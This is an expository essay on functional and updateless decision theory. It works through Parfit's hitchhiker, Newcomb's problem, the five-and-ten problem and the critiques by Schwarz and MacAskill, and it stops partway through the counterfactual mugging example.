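# Functional and Updateless Decision Theory for Agents Whose Choices Affect Their Own Later Reasoning

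## Choices that change later choices

Decision theory studies how an agent (a person, a firm, a computer program) ought to choose when it is unsure what will follow. Its textbook problems mostly involve a single choice, but many real choices affect how the same agent will choose later. Examples include making a promise or a plan, deciding to stop thinking about a question, and, for a program, changing its own code. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* uses the term "dynamic choice problem" for the trouble that arises when an agent makes a series of choices over time.

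Functional decision theory (FDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT) are two responses to this kind of problem. An FDT agent chooses as if it were settling what its decision procedure outputs everywhere, including in the reasoning of anyone who predicts it. A UDT agent chooses the action or policy that is best according to the probabilities it held before it observed anything. A policy specifies an action for every observation the agent might make. Both ideas can seem odd without an example in which more ordinary reasoning leads to a bad outcome.

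### Parfit's hitchhiker

The best-known case comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and persons* (1984). The blog post *Reasons and Persons What Is Self* (2013) quotes the passage, in which a man's car breaks down in the desert at midnight. He offers the only other driver a great reward, payable once they reach his home. He is "transparent, unable to deceive others", and he knows that he never denies himself anything. Once he is home, paying would be worse for him than not paying.

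Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, give a version with numbers. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers a ride to the city if the agent will go to a cash machine there and hand over $1,000. The driver has no way to enforce the deal afterwards but detects lies with 99% accuracy. If the driver leaves the agent behind, the agent loses the equivalent of $1,000,000. (Dollars here stand for how much the agent cares, so a dollar is worth the same to it rich or poor.)

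Suppose the agent reaches the city and reconsiders whether to pay. The ride has already happened, so keeping the $1,000 will not put the agent back in the desert, and handing it over gains the agent nothing. The agent therefore keeps the money. But an agent that can reason this way in the city can also foresee, while still in the desert, that it will do so. It therefore cannot honestly say "I will pay", and the driver, who can tell that it is lying, leaves it in the desert.

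This can happen to an agent that isn't weak-willed. At each moment the agent does what it then judges best, and it would gladly have paid $1,000 to save its life. If the driver errs equally often about honest and dishonest passengers, an agent that would pay loses $10,990 on average, and an agent that would not pay loses $990,000. *Parfit's Hitchhiker* points out that the driver only has to be fairly good at reading faces, not superhuman. Even if the driver is right just 51% of the time, agents that would pay lose $19,490 less on average than agents that would not.

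### Two standard theories

To say what went wrong, or whether anything did, one needs an account of what makes an option best. The usual one is expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of those numbers, with each outcome weighted by how probable it is if the agent does the act:

EU(a) = Σ P(o, if a) × U(o)

where a is the act and the sum runs over the possible outcomes o. Almost everyone in this debate accepts the formula. They disagree about the words "if a". Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, leaves a placeholder at that spot, and gets a different decision theory for each way of filling it.

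Evidential decision theory (EDT) fills it with ordinary conditional probability. The agent asks how likely each outcome is, given everything it has observed (x) and given that it does a:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a, x) × U(o)

An EDT agent therefore picks the act that would be the best news to learn it had taken. Causal decision theory (CDT) fills the gap with the act's effects:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(a), x) × U(o)

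The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It means the agent imagines the act being set from outside, so that the act no longer depends on its usual causes. The agent then recalculates only what the act causes and holds everything else fixed.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference with someone who can take a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. If we learn that a sensible person took the $1, we should suspect a good reason, such as a stranger nearby who buys $1 bills for $1,000. This inference uses conditional probability. But if we ask what would happen if this person took the $1 instead of the $100, the answer is that they would be $99 poorer.

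Once the hitchhiker is in the city, its observations x include its location. Paying has no effect on the rescue, so a CDT agent keeps the money. An EDT agent also keeps the money, because it already knows it was rescued and paying gives it no further evidence about that. Because the driver can predict these choices, both agents die in the desert, either every time or 99 times in 100, depending on the driver's accuracy.

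### Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma

The two theories recommend different choices in a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes and may take both or only box B. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor with a 99% success rate has already put the million in box B if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left box B empty if it predicted that the agent would take both.

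An EDT agent takes one box. Box B is 99% likely to be full given that it takes one box, for an expected $990,000, but only 1% likely to be full given that it takes both, for an expected $11,000. A CDT agent takes both. Its act cannot change what is in box B, so it assigns a fixed probability p to the box being full, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever p is. The predictor foresees this, so the CDT agent usually leaves with $1,000.

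Defenders of CDT acknowledge that two-boxers leave with less money. They answer that the predictor rewards irrational people, and that such rewards don't count against a theory of rationality. This respectable position still has supporters. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) defends two-boxing, while calling FDT an interesting alternative to both CDT and EDT. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39% chose two boxes and 31% chose one. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, suggests that the stalemate persists partly because authors often claim that one theory outperforms another without defining good performance.

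The second puzzle replaces the predictor with the agent's psychological twin. The two sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Each knows that the other reasons in exactly the same way.

A CDT agent defects, because defecting adds $1,000 whatever the twin does and has no effect on the other room. The twin reasons the same way, and each collects $1,000. An EDT agent cooperates, because its own cooperation is strong evidence that the twin is cooperating too. The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that this is Newcomb's problem, with the twin playing the part of the prediction. An EDT agent can also cooperate with an imperfect copy. If the twin matches the agent's act 90% of the time, cooperating has an evidential expectation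 of $900,000 and defecting has one of $101,000.

### Binding oneself in advance

A precommitment is a step taken now that forces a particular choice later. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Suppose that before meeting the driver, the hitchhiker can sign an order that makes its bank transfer $1,000 to any rescuer on arrival in the city. A CDT agent signs because its signature will cause the driver to believe its promise to pay. An EDT agent signs because having signed is strong evidence that it will be rescued. On the figures above, either agent would pay up to $979,010 for the chance to sign.

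So these agents will pay to stop themselves from doing what they will later consider best. An agent is dynamically consistent if, when the time comes, it wants to carry out the plan that looked best beforehand, and the hitchhiker does not. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) gives the same calculation for a similar case, a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent and the predictor fills box B only if it predicts that the agent will leave the $1,000 behind on seeing box B full. CDT and EDT agents take both boxes when they see the million, so they rarely see it. They average $11,000, but would average $990,010 if they could bind themselves beforehand to take only box B when it is full. The gap is again $979,010 because the two problems have the same structure.

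A CDT agent has reason to bind itself only while doing so can still cause a better outcome. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, consider programmers who can edit an agent that will play the prisoner's dilemma against its own copy. If they write the code before it is copied, they should not write a CDT agent, since both copies will defect. If the copy already exists and they can edit only one of the two, CDT correctly recommends making that one defect.

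A causal theorist can object that none of this is inconsistency. Unlike Ulysses, who fears that his desires will change, the hitchhiker has the same desires in the desert and in the city: it would rather live than die, and would rather keep $1,000 than lose it. It pays for the bank order because the order affects what the driver does. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, sets out a version of this reply for Newcomb's problem and rejects it. By stipulation, the predictor is as good at foreseeing people who decide on the spot as people who resolved a week earlier. Anyone who takes one box gets the same result, whenever they made up their mind, so paying to decide early gains them nothing. The causal theorist can still say, correctly, that the early resolver causes the million while the late decider merely receives it. The two sides mostly disagree about whether that difference should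 matter to someone who wants the million, and ending up poorer does not by itself prove the causal theorist wrong.

EDT has a similar difficulty. Yudkowsky's example is a drug trial in which a coin flip, in effect, assigns each subject one of two sodas. One soda produces an unconscious craving for chocolate ice cream and comes with a million dollars, while the other produces a craving for vanilla and comes with nothing. Anyone who eats vanilla gets an extra $1,000, but the flavour eaten doesn't affect who gets the million. Among past subjects, 90% of those who ate each flavour had drunk the soda that produces a craving for it. An EDT agent choosing after it drinks the soda eats chocolate, because doing so is evidence that it got the million. If asked to commit before drinking, it commits to vanilla, because a choice made that early is not evidence of which soda it will get, and vanilla pays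 $1,000 more.

One proposal is to keep CDT and add precommitments where needed. *Is CDT with precommitment enough* objects that people mostly cannot precommit. Someone who resolves tonight to wash the dishes tomorrow must still decide tomorrow whether to do it. Meacham distinguishes two senses of "binding oneself". It may mean having an extra option, like the bank order, that leads straight to the result of a plan, or having the willpower to follow through on any plan one makes. Extra options help a CDT agent, but willpower does not, because an agent that plans to pay in the city and then does pay, against CDT's advice at that moment, has stopped following CDT.

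An agent can need to bind itself even when no predictor is involved. Meacham retells a case from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004) in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the last, and offers them to Eve faster and faster over two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, and each piece is worth its share of that. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10. Taking any one piece makes her slightly better off, whatever she does about the others, so she takes every piece and ends at minus 9. Arntzenius and his colleagues concluded that the fault lies in Eve's inability to bind herself, not in her decision theory. Meacham thinks this is too lenient on the theory.

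### How a choice reaches later reasoning

These cases mix several ways that a choice can affect the agent's later thinking, and the theories treat those ways differently.

A choice can change how an agent later reasons. A program that edits its own decision rule will use the new rule afterwards. A person who takes an addictive drug or manages to forget something will later weigh options with different desires or beliefs. *Decisions in Dynamic Settings* is about options like these, which change the agent's beliefs and desires and therefore the options' own expected utility. The rule of maximizing expected utility does not specify how to account for that change. But the later reasoning is an effect of the earlier choice, so a CDT agent can account for it like any other effect.

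Sometimes an agent makes a later decision by repeating the same reasoning. Suppose an agent is deciding whether to skip today's exercise, and next week will face the same question with the same information and preferences. Even if today's choice doesn't cause next week's, the two will match, because the same procedure gives the same answer on the same inputs. Two working calculators likewise both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048 (the sum is Yudkowsky and Soares's). In this case, a CDT agent will treat next week's decision as unaffected by today's, just as it would treat the decision of a twin in another room. In real life, skipping today may also weaken a habit, which is a causal effect. It can be hard to tell how much of the link between two similar decisions is causal and how much comes from their shared reasoning.

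A choice can also set a plan that the agent is free to reopen in later reasoning. Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, stresses that an agent who has made a decision about the future remains in rational control at the time of action, and that the decision does not trigger a mechanism that takes over. Even so, past decisions seem to have authority over the agent, and philosophers of intention have long tried to explain where that authority comes from.

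The hitchhiker might face all of these in one night. It could take a pill that made it unable to break its promise. What the driver reads in its face depends on the same reasoning the hitchhiker will carry out in the city. Without the pill, its promise is a plan that it can abandon at the cash machine.

### Where the theories came from

FDT and UDT share a remedy, which is to act as one would ideally have precommitted to act. According to MacDermott and colleagues, an agent that does this gets the same results as if it had precommitted, without needing the chance to do so. Philosophers came close to this idea before anyone tried to write it as an algorithm. MacDermott and colleagues credit David Gauthier's 1994 article "Assure and Threaten" and Meacham's 2010 paper with proposals on which the agent selects the best policy instead of the best act. Meacham's version, cohesive decision theory,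 has evidential and causal forms and does not use the idea that two separate reasoners may be running the same computation.

That idea developed mostly outside the universities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, started the discussion site LessWrong in February 2009, and its members were soon debating his "timeless decision theory", which he had described only in fragments. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, grew tired of waiting for a full account and posted *Towards a New Decision Theory*, an attempt to combine ideas from the site with some of his own. *Timeline of decision theory* dates the post to 13 August 2009. Dai asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm, S, that must return an output for an input X. If S returns Y instead of Z, then every program anywhere that calls S with input X receives Y instead of Z. The agent should consider all those consequences when it chooses.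 Dai's algorithm also never updates its probabilities on X, and this feature later gave updateless decision theory its name. Dai mentions the name only in a note added to the post afterwards.

Yudkowsky published his own account, timeless decision theory, in 2010. A timeless decision theorist treats its decision as the output of an abstract computation that other things in the world may share or mirror, so it takes one box and cooperates with its twin. Unlike Dai's agent, it still takes into account what it has observed when it chooses. In 2017, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presented FDT as a successor. An FDT agent takes one box, cooperates with its twin and pays the driver. MacDermott and colleagues analyse FDT as a combination of Dai's refusal to update and a logical notion of dependence in place of CDT's physical one. The logical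 part is less finished. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledged that they had no general method for working out what would be different if a mathematical function gave an output other than its actual one.

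## Functional decision theory: choosing the output of one's own reasoning

An FDT agent chooses the output of its decision function, so it has to work out what else in the world would change along with that output. Yudkowsky and Soares call this connection subjunctive dependence. Two things are subjunctively dependent when both depend on the output of the same function, even if neither affects the other.

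### Two calculators

If the previous section's two calculators, both adding 6288 and 1048, were in Paris and Tokyo, anyone who read 7336 on one display could be nearly certain that the other showed the same number, although no signal passed between them. The inference is only as reliable as the machines, since a cosmic ray might have disrupted one of the circuits.

The two calculators share a history of engineering, but their displays would match even without this common cause. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a calculator on the far side of the universe, built by aliens who discovered arithmetic for themselves, which would still display the same answer as one built on Earth.

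Ordinary causation is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever the calculator shows, her note depends on the sum because the display causes her to write it. Correlation alone is not enough for subjunctive dependence. If both calculators happen to be pink, the one in Tokyo would still be pink had the scribe bought a green one.

The predictor in Newcomb's problem has some model of the agent, perhaps a mental picture or a computer simulation. If the model is accurate, it and the agent are like the two calculators. The smoking lesion problem, which the philosopher Brian Skyrms published in 1980, involves no such model. In it, a lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time, and smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping the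 cancer is worth $1,000,000. An EDT agent refrains, because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. A CDT agent smokes. An FDT agent also smokes, because a different output from its decision function would change whether it smokes but not whether it has the lesion.

So an FDT agent takes one box and smokes, a combination that earlier philosophers thought no consistent theory could recommend. Yudkowsky and Soares give little weight to the smoking case, which they call badly confused. In a population of EDT agents, nobody would smoke, so there would be no correlation for an EDT agent to worry about.

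### The formula

The previous section gave the CDT formula as

EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(a), x) × U(o)

In the same notation, the FDT formula is

EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(F(x) = a)) × U(o)

where F(x) is the output of the agent's own decision function when its observations are x. (In the paper, the function's inputs also include the agent's probabilities and a graph, a diagram whose arrows run from each variable to whatever depends on it.)

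In the CDT formula, the agent imagines setting a physical fact, the movement of its body, and recalculates whatever that movement causes. An FDT agent instead imagines setting a logical fact, the output of a function, and recalculates everything the graph connects to that output, including its own act and any accurate prediction of that act.

They also differ in what the agent does with its observations. In the CDT formula, the agent conditions on x, so it discards every possibility in which it would have observed something else. In the FDT formula, x only determines which variable the agent sets. An agent that sees a full box considers what would follow from different values of F(full), and an agent that sees an empty box does the same for F(empty). The observation can still change what the agent does, but the agent keeps the other possibilities in its calculation.

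A function can refer to itself while working out its own output without circularity, because the agent only needs a variable that stands for the output and doesn't need to know its value in advance. The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that programs can contain and use accurate descriptions of themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version in which the agent sets a whole policy at once, as UDT agents do, but they use the simpler formula throughout their paper.

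### Solving Newcomb's problem

In an FDT agent's graph for Newcomb's problem, arrows run from F to the agent's act and to the prediction, and another runs from the prediction to the contents of box B. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the agent compares:

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

An FDT agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem. An EDT agent calculates the same figures, but it does so by treating its act as evidence about what the box contains, and that kind of reasoning also leads it not to smoke in the smoking lesion problem.

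The causal theorist will repeat that, whatever is in box B, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this comparison varies what the agent's body does while holding its decision function's output fixed. They liken it to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 while 6288 + 1048 is still 7336. I doubt this will persuade a convinced two-boxer, who wants to hold the prediction fixed because the predictor has already left. Yudkowsky and Soares more or less concede the point, since they say that which act dominates depends on how one imagines the alternatives.

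### When the agent can see the money

In the transparent version, the predictor fills box B only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind when the agent sees that box B is full. Suppose the agent sees that box B is full. Let q be the probability that the agent would take both boxes if it saw that box B was empty.

If F(full) is "one box", the predictor foresees this 99% of the time, and the agent gets the million. The other 1% of the time the predictor errs, the agent sees an empty box, and it collects $1,000 with probability q:

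0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10q

If F(full) is "both boxes", the predictor usually foresees that and leaves box B empty. Only an error lets the agent collect everything:

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990q

(The paper misprints this last sum.) An agent that sees an empty box gains nothing by leaving the $1,000, so q should be 1, which gives the previous section's totals of $990,010 and $11,000. Whatever the value of q, leaving the $1,000 when the box is full comes out ahead by at least $979,010.

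In the ordinary version of the problem, the agent observes nothing relevant, so setting the function instead of the act is enough to make it take one box. Here, an agent that set F(full) but also conditioned on seeing the box full would discard every case in which the predictor had left the box empty. It would then compare $1,000,000 with $1,001,000 and take both boxes, as a CDT agent does. To leave the $1,000, the agent must also calculate its probabilities without conditioning on what it sees.

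Many people find this hard to accept, because the agent can see a million dollars and knows the money won't vanish if it takes both boxes, yet it still leaves $1,000 behind. It does so because an FDT agent's beliefs about the actual world are separate from the scenarios it imagines when it compares options. It believes the box is full, but when it imagines taking both, it imagines its function giving a different output on seeing a full box. The predictor would probably have foreseen that, so in the imagined scenario the agent is probably looking at an empty box. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with asking what else in mathematics would be different if Fermat's last theorem were false.

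The same holds in the ordinary version. Once the agent has worked out that it takes one box, it is 99% sure that box B is full, but it still leaves the other box. Its figures of $990,000 and $11,000 don't depend on how likely box B is to be full as things stand, so becoming surer of that changes neither figure.

Soares offers another way to picture this in *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). To predict the agent's choice, the predictor must consider what the agent would do on seeing a full box. The agent can reason as if it isn't yet sure whether its situation is real or only the one the predictor is considering. If it would take both boxes, an accurate predictor will make sure the situation never becomes real.

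This sounds much like an argument a causal theorist could accept. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, consider an agent that thinks it may be a simulation the predictor is running. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million. If it is the real agent, taking one box costs $1,000. If both possibilities are equally likely, taking one box is worth $499,500 more on average, so a CDT agent takes one box. *When to take one box, when to take two* adds that predicting someone's thoughts with near-perfect accuracy would require simulating them, so CDT agents would take one box in exactly the cases that make two-boxing look foolish.

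But the reasoning is different. Cooper and colleagues point out that an agent that might be a simulation affects either its real act or the prediction, without knowing which, whereas an FDT agent treats itself as settling both at once. The simulation argument has the advantage of not requiring anyone to imagine a mathematical falsehood. It can also work with an imperfect predictor. Suppose a predictor flips a coin, simulates the agent on tails and guesses at random on heads, and so is right 75% of the time. Philosophers disagree about whether the agent should then assign a probability of a quarter or a third to being the simulation, but a CDT agent takes one box either way. Cooper and colleagues extend the method to cases in which other people's behaviour varies continuously with the agent's policy. They show that when it varies in sudden jumps, sometimes no reasonable assignment of probabilities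 works.

### Supposing the impossible

The calculations above required working out what would happen if F(full) were "both boxes". But F is a mathematical function, so if it outputs "one box" on that input, it does so in every possible world, just as 6288 + 1048 is 7336 in every one. An FDT agent therefore relies on counterpossibles, which are conditionals whose "if" part is logically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares say FDT's main drawback compared with CDT is the lack of a good account of counterpossibles.

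Yudkowsky and Soares also supplied the graphs themselves rather than deriving them. Pearl showed how to infer a causal graph from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for subjunctive dependence. They call this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT.

The agent can't avoid the impossible supposition by asking what would happen if it used a different decision function. Using a different function is possible, but the predictor is predicting the one the agent actually uses. For the prediction to change, the agent must imagine the predictor treating that function as though it behaved like another one, which reintroduces the impossibility.

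The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a journal and later published the objections as *On Functional Decision Theory*. One is that anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, which is why mathematicians can prove a claim by deriving a contradiction from its denial. If counterpossibles work this way, then box B would be both empty and full if F(full) were "both boxes". Another objection is that an agent no longer has coherent probabilities if it remains certain of the axioms of arithmetic while supposing something they refute, yet Yudkowsky and Soares justify their formula partly with a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce that assumes coherence.

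Schwarz also asks how much else should change when the agent supposes that F gives a different output in Newcomb's problem. If F's output in an unrelated problem changes too, the agent might choose an act in Newcomb's problem because of the benefits of acting differently in the unrelated one.

Schwarz wonders why the agent can't just suppose "I am the kind of agent who takes one box", which is an ordinary possibility. This would probably work for a predictor who has examined this particular agent. It seems less suited to a twin on the far side of the universe, because the twin's character is a separate fact from the agent's. I suspect that is why Yudkowsky and Soares want the supposition to be about the function itself.

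They reply to such worries that people already reason about counterpossibles, suppositions that could not be true. Mathematicians reason sensibly about what would follow from a conjecture before anyone has settled it, even though either the conjecture or its denial is impossible. An FDT agent needs only a narrow range of counterpossibles, mostly about how others would have predicted it. This reply is fair as long as the agent doesn't know what it will choose, because it can then treat the question as computational uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what follows from what it already knows. The problem arises when the agent can work out its choice before making it.

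In the MIRI exchange, Soares criticizes CDT's counterfactuals. A deterministic agent will do only one thing, so whenever it weighs its options, it imagines things that cannot happen. This is true under every decision theory, but the theories differ over which impossibilities the agent should imagine. A CDT agent that takes both boxes from a perfect predictor and gets $1,000 will say it would have gotten nothing by taking one box, so it is imagining that a perfect predictor made a mistake.

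I think this answers the charge that FDT agents are uniquely deluded, but it doesn't answer Schwarz's objection. A CDT agent imagines something that the state of the world and the laws of physics rule out, and Pearl and others have given workable rules for supposing such things. No comparable rules exist for supposing that arithmetic is different.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that uses ordinary logic instead of a graph to deduce what follows from each of its possible outputs can go badly wrong, as the five-and-ten problem shows. Benja Fallenstein described the problem in a note from a December 2013 MIRI workshop, *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives a version with explicit code.

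An agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about money. It knows its own source code and the code of its world, which pays out whatever the agent takes. It spends some time looking for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds such a proof with x larger than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

Suppose there is a proof of the sentence "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". The agent will find the proof and, because it favours the $5, take the $5. It will get $5, so the first half of the sentence is true. It will not take the $10, and in standard logic a conditional with a false "if" part counts as true, so the second half is true as well. Therefore, if the sentence is provable, it is true.

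The agent can follow this reasoning too. According to a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, any system of the relevant kind that can prove "if this sentence is provable, then it is true" about some sentence can also prove that sentence. So the proof exists, and an agent with enough time finds it and takes the $5, which means that more thinking causes the mistake instead of correcting it.

The code is slightly contrived, since the agent takes the $10 only by default. Demski and Garrabrant therefore consider an agent that looks for short proofs first and acts on whichever comparison it proves first. In this simple world, the agent takes the $10. But rewriting the world's code to do the same thing in a more convoluted way can make the spurious proof the shortest one.

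Reasoning with probabilities runs into a similar problem. An agent that is certain it won't take the $10 cannot calculate its expected payoff conditional on taking it, because the calculation divides zero by zero. Adding a little doubt does not reliably help. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a choice between $1 and $100 in which, very rarely, a cosmic ray makes the agent do the opposite of what it would have done. The agent then needs a $1,000 hospital check. An EDT agent that expects to take the $1 reasons that if it takes the $100, a cosmic ray must have hit it, and it will lose $900 overall. So it takes the $1, as it expected.

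Another cure is to make the agent occasionally try each option at moments it cannot foresee. In the plain five-and-ten problem, it then learns that $10 is more than $5. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a variant in which this fails for agents that assign probabilities to mathematical claims they have not yet proved. The agent gets a reward for taking the $10 but a much larger one if a predictor expects it to take the $5. Its random trials are unrelated to the prediction, so it learns that taking the $10 is profitable but never learns how much more it would earn by reliably taking the $5. Demski and Garrabrant make the same point with someone applying to be a security guard. An interviewer who is a superb judge of character would reject an applicant who habitually steals but can't foresee a random theft, so a random theft may still be profitable.

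An FDT agent with the right graph has no trouble here. It sets F to "take the $10", reads off $10, and takes it. The five-and-ten problem arises when an agent has to work out for itself what depends on its choice. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the answer looks obvious to us because, in describing the problem, we have already divided the world into an agent and everything else. An agent inside the world has to make that division itself, and nobody knows how to specify a general method for doing so.

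### Which predictors run the agent's function?

Even with good rules for counterpossibles, an FDT agent must know which things in the world run its function. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), William MacAskill argues that most predictors wouldn't run it. In his example, Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and the predictor only checks where people come from. An FDT agent would treat this as mere correlation and take both boxes. But the appeal of taking one box, which was supposed to motivate the theory, didn't seem to depend on how the predictor works. MacAskill concludes that without an account of subjunctive dependence, FDT is more a "promissory note" than a theory.

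I think Abram Demski was right to suggest accepting the result. *When to take one box, when to take two* describes a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, where a predictor might reach 80% accuracy from church membership, library loans or bowling scores. Someone who learns that the million depended on their library loans has little reason to give up $1,000, since reasoning differently now would not have changed what they borrowed. If this feels different from facing a predictor who has followed one's reasoning step by step, then the intuition for taking one box does depend on the predictor's method.

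MacAskill's next objection is that FDT's advice would change abruptly. If a physical condition, like the smoking lesion, inclines people to take one box and also mechanically causes money to be in their boxes, an FDT agent should take both boxes. But if the mechanism is gradually made more like a mind, until it is a full simulation of the agent, at some point a tiny physical change switches the advice from two boxes to one.

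A flip in advice is not a fault in itself. An EDT agent also switches to one box once the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05%, but at that point the two options are equally good. The objection applies only if the value of an option jumps, and it needn't jump if dependence comes in degrees. Suppose the predictor works through the agent's reasoning with probability r and otherwise goes by nationality. Taking one box then gains r × $1,000,000 and costs $1,000, so its net value changes smoothly with r, and the advice switches at r = 0.001. Sjölander finds the same threshold in a more general model, in which the prediction responds to how likely the agent's decision theory is to take both boxes. If the response is always stronger than the ratio of the small prize to the large one, taking one box is best.

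But MacAskill's series involves a single mechanism rather than a lottery. The agent may understand this mechanism completely, and it resembles the agent's reasoning a bit more at each step. The question is how much the agent's choice determines when the mechanism only partly resembles its reasoning. Demski and Garrabrant report the idea that an agent's control should fall off sharply as the logical correlation weakens, and then ask how that would work. Cooper and colleagues have a graded measure, but it records how the agent expects others to behave given its own policy, whatever the reason, so it would not distinguish a passport check from a simulation.

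MacAskill's deepest objection is that there may be no fact about which function a physical system is running. A foreign calculator might show a minus sign wherever ours would omit it, and omit it wherever ours would show it. It is computing the negative of each sum if the sign means what it means to us, but the same sums as ours if people there use the sign for positive numbers, even though the machine is physically the same either way. So whether a predictor ran the agent's function, and therefore what the agent should do, would depend on how somebody chooses to read the symbols.

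I find the calculator example less troubling than the broader problem it leads to. However we read the minus sign, the foreign display depends on what 6288 + 1048 is, and an FDT agent can take that dependence into account without deciding whether the two machines run "the same" function. MacAskill anticipates this answer and thinks the problem would return, because with enough freedom in matching physical states to the steps of a computation, a great many things run a great many algorithms. If some part of the US economy happened to match the agent's decision function, the agent would have to imagine the economy changing along with its choice of boxes. A defender could require the match to hold even for inputs that never came up, which would exclude most coincidences. It is an open question whether any such rule can exclude all of them and still include every genuine predictor.

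In a reply to the critique, Demski says that the name FDT was meant to cover a family of theories and that some of its vagueness was deliberate. Demski adds that similar problems affect other theories, for example when an EDT agent that is a computer program can prove too much about its own actions. This is true, as the division by zero shows. But a CDT agent never has to ask which function its body is computing, so this objection does not apply to CDT.

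### How much of a person is the function?

Soares has an answer to part of this. A predictor may need to reproduce only the procedure that settles a given decision, not the whole person. It might know that someone would take one box without knowing what picture they would draw. Similarly, two strangers may do the same simple arithmetic and make the same choice in a stag hunt, a game in which each does best if both hunt the stag, but a player who hunts it alone gets nothing. Soares would say that one calculation governs both choices, not that either stranger controls the other. If the strangers had to draw pictures to amuse a child, with a bonus for drawing the same thing, they would probably fail to match, because a drawing depends on much more of what each person is like. The same is true of someone who is still torn over Newcomb's problem. Their choice depends on more of what they are like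 than the choice of someone who settled on a rule years ago, so it is harder to predict by running a simple rule.

This makes it easier to believe that real predictors sometimes run the relevant procedure. But it also departs from the paper's formula, in which the function takes the agent's entire set of beliefs as input. No two strangers have the same beliefs, so the function they share must be coarser, and there is no rule for how coarse it should be.

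The same question arises between a person's present and future selves. In Yudkowsky and Soares's numerical version of the earlier exercise example, getting fit is worth $1,000,000 and takes a few dozen trips to the gym, and skipping any one trip is worth $1,000. A CDT agent skips every time, while an FDT agent treats next week's decision as the same as today's and goes. If getting fit takes thirty-six trips, the FDT agent ends up $964,000 better off than if it had never gone.

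But next week the agent will remember having gone this week, so strictly speaking its observations will be different, and F(this week) and F(next week) will be separate variables. If the agent sets only the first and holds the second fixed, it has no more reason to go than a CDT agent. It can avoid this problem by ignoring the memory, if it has some way to tell which differences are relevant, or by choosing what to do in all the weeks at once, before it knows which one it is in.

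## Updateless decision theory: choosing as one would have before learning

A UDT agent decides whether to go to the gym as it would have before the first week. It uses its prior, the probabilities it held before the relevant observations, and in the later version of the theory it picks a whole policy at once. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Updateless decision theories* credits the idea jointly to Wei Dai and Vladimir Nesov.

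### Dropping the update

An ordinary agent revises its probabilities based on what it has seen, then picks the act with the highest expected utility. *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* reduces UDT to a single change, in which the agent skips the revision and maximizes its unconditional expected utility.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, give a definition of Dai's original theory, now known as UDT 1.0. In the notation of the earlier sections it is

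EU(a) = Σ P(o | F(x) = a) × U(o)

where P is the prior and F is again the agent's decision function. "F(x) = a" means that the agent would do a if it observed x. It does not mean that the agent has observed x. A hitchhiker still in the desert either would or would not pay in the city, and can ask how likely it is to get a ride in each case. As in FDT, possibilities in which the agent sees something other than x keep their full weight.

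This is the FDT formula without the "do". The agent treats "F(x) = a" as information and conditions on it, much as an EDT agent conditions on its act, instead of setting the output of its function. It can condition on this only while it is unsure what F(x) is. Demski and colleagues therefore read the expression as a sentence in the agent's own language, roughly "I do a here", and not as a table of outputs the agent has already looked up.

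### Counterfactual mugging

Nesov published the standard test case in 2009. Omega, a perfect predictor, flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. The agent knows these rules. The coin has landed heads, and Omega is asking for the $10.

By the prior, the two policies are worth:

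Pay: ½ × (−$10) + ½ × $100 = $45

Refuse: $0

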